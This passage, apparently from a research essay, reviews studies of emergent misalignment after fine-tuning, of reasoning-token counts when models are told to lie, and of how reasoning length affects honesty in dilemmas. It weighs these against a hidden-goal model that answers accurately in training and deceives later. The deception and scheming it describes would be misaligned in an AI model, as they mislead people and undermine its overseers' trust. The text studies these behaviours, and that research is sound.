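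Li and colleagues doubt that the effect is so general, because they could predict where misalignment would appear. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 test questions were to the fine-tuning data. Another language model then rated how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were, from 0 to 100. Answers tended to be less evil the further the question was from the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and rating. For the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

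The correlation overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the best-performing network layer. The ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.60).

Li and colleagues also rewrote some of the training data without changing its content, for example by turning medical advice into code or insecure code into advice. This cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Other researchers had suggested that different kinds of bad training data push a model's internal activity in the same direction. Li and colleagues found this for bad medical and financial advice, but not for bad medical advice and insecure code. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the directions had a similarity of 0.77 for the first pair and −0.04 for the second. Removing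 the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

These results fit a collection of local habits better than a single new goal guiding the whole model. But the experiments don't measure description length or running time, and the misaligned models in them openly recommend harmful things rather than predicting well for now in order to mispredict later. The experiments show how bad behaviour spreads from one topic to another, which is only part of what a hidden-goal model would need.

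### The reasoning that deception needs

One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay thought deception must take more computation than honesty, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the false story, but added that this might be only tiny evidence against scheming. Counting reasoning tokens is one way to measure the extra computation. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that Gemma-4-e4b, Qwen-3.5-9b and GPT-OSS-120B wrote before answering multiple-choice questions.

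Each model answered 210 questions under three instructions: to role-play someone who always says what is true, always says what is false, or doesn't care whether what they say is true. After removing unusable runs and filling gaps from spare ones, Morales and colleagues had 11 to 19 complete passes through the questions for Qwen and GPT-OSS, and 20 for Gemma. They left out answers that contradicted the instruction, such as a correct answer from a model told to lie.

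All three models used fewer reasoning tokens when told to be truthful than under either of the other instructions. Gemma sometimes answered without any reasoning, and it was more likely to reason when told to be untruthful. The study therefore measures running time directly, but the models lied because the prompt told them to, and none had a hidden goal of its own.

Morales and colleagues predicted that the indifferent role would need the fewest tokens, because someone who ignores the truth doesn't have to work it out or suppress it. But it needed more than truthfulness did. Part of the extra reasoning seen with deception may therefore come from following an odd instruction rather than from deceiving anyone.

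The experiment also measures token use at the wrong time to inform the choice between H and G. A hidden-goal model gives accurate answers throughout training, so the extra computation it needs at that stage is the reasoning that leads it to be accurate. If lying takes more tokens, the model would use them only once it starts to lie, when training may be over. To measure the relevant computation, researchers would have to compare two models that give the same truthful answers, one of which does so to serve another goal. Morales and colleagues leave hidden objectives and learned deception to future work.

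In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead varied how much models reasoned before making a choice. They gave the models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters either answered at once or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. For Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers set the level of reasoning to low, medium or high.

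The models preferred the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning first made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Nobody had trained or told them to deceive, so any dishonesty arose in ordinary training.

The arguments in the reasoning text don't fully explain the change. Another model, given the text without the final decision, guessed the decision correctly about 97% of the time when it was honest but only 53% of the time, close to chance, when it was deceptive. Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, generating the answer again or adding noise to the network's internal activity turned many deceptive answers into honest ones, and rarely did the reverse. On this account, reasoning disturbs the model similarly, so the model tends to end up at the more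 stable answer.

This is compatible with the finding that lies take more tokens, because Morales and colleagues told the models whether to be truthful and counted the tokens, while Yuan and colleagues set the amount of reasoning and let the models choose. The second result is still a problem for the hope that penalising computation will favour honesty. In these dilemmas, the models that had to answer fastest were the least honest, presumably because their dishonest answers came from habit rather than planning. A hidden-goal model that has to work out when to deceive might instead become more honest when its reasoning is limited, but Yuan and colleagues measured only which option a model recommends, not whether it had any goal behind the recommendation.
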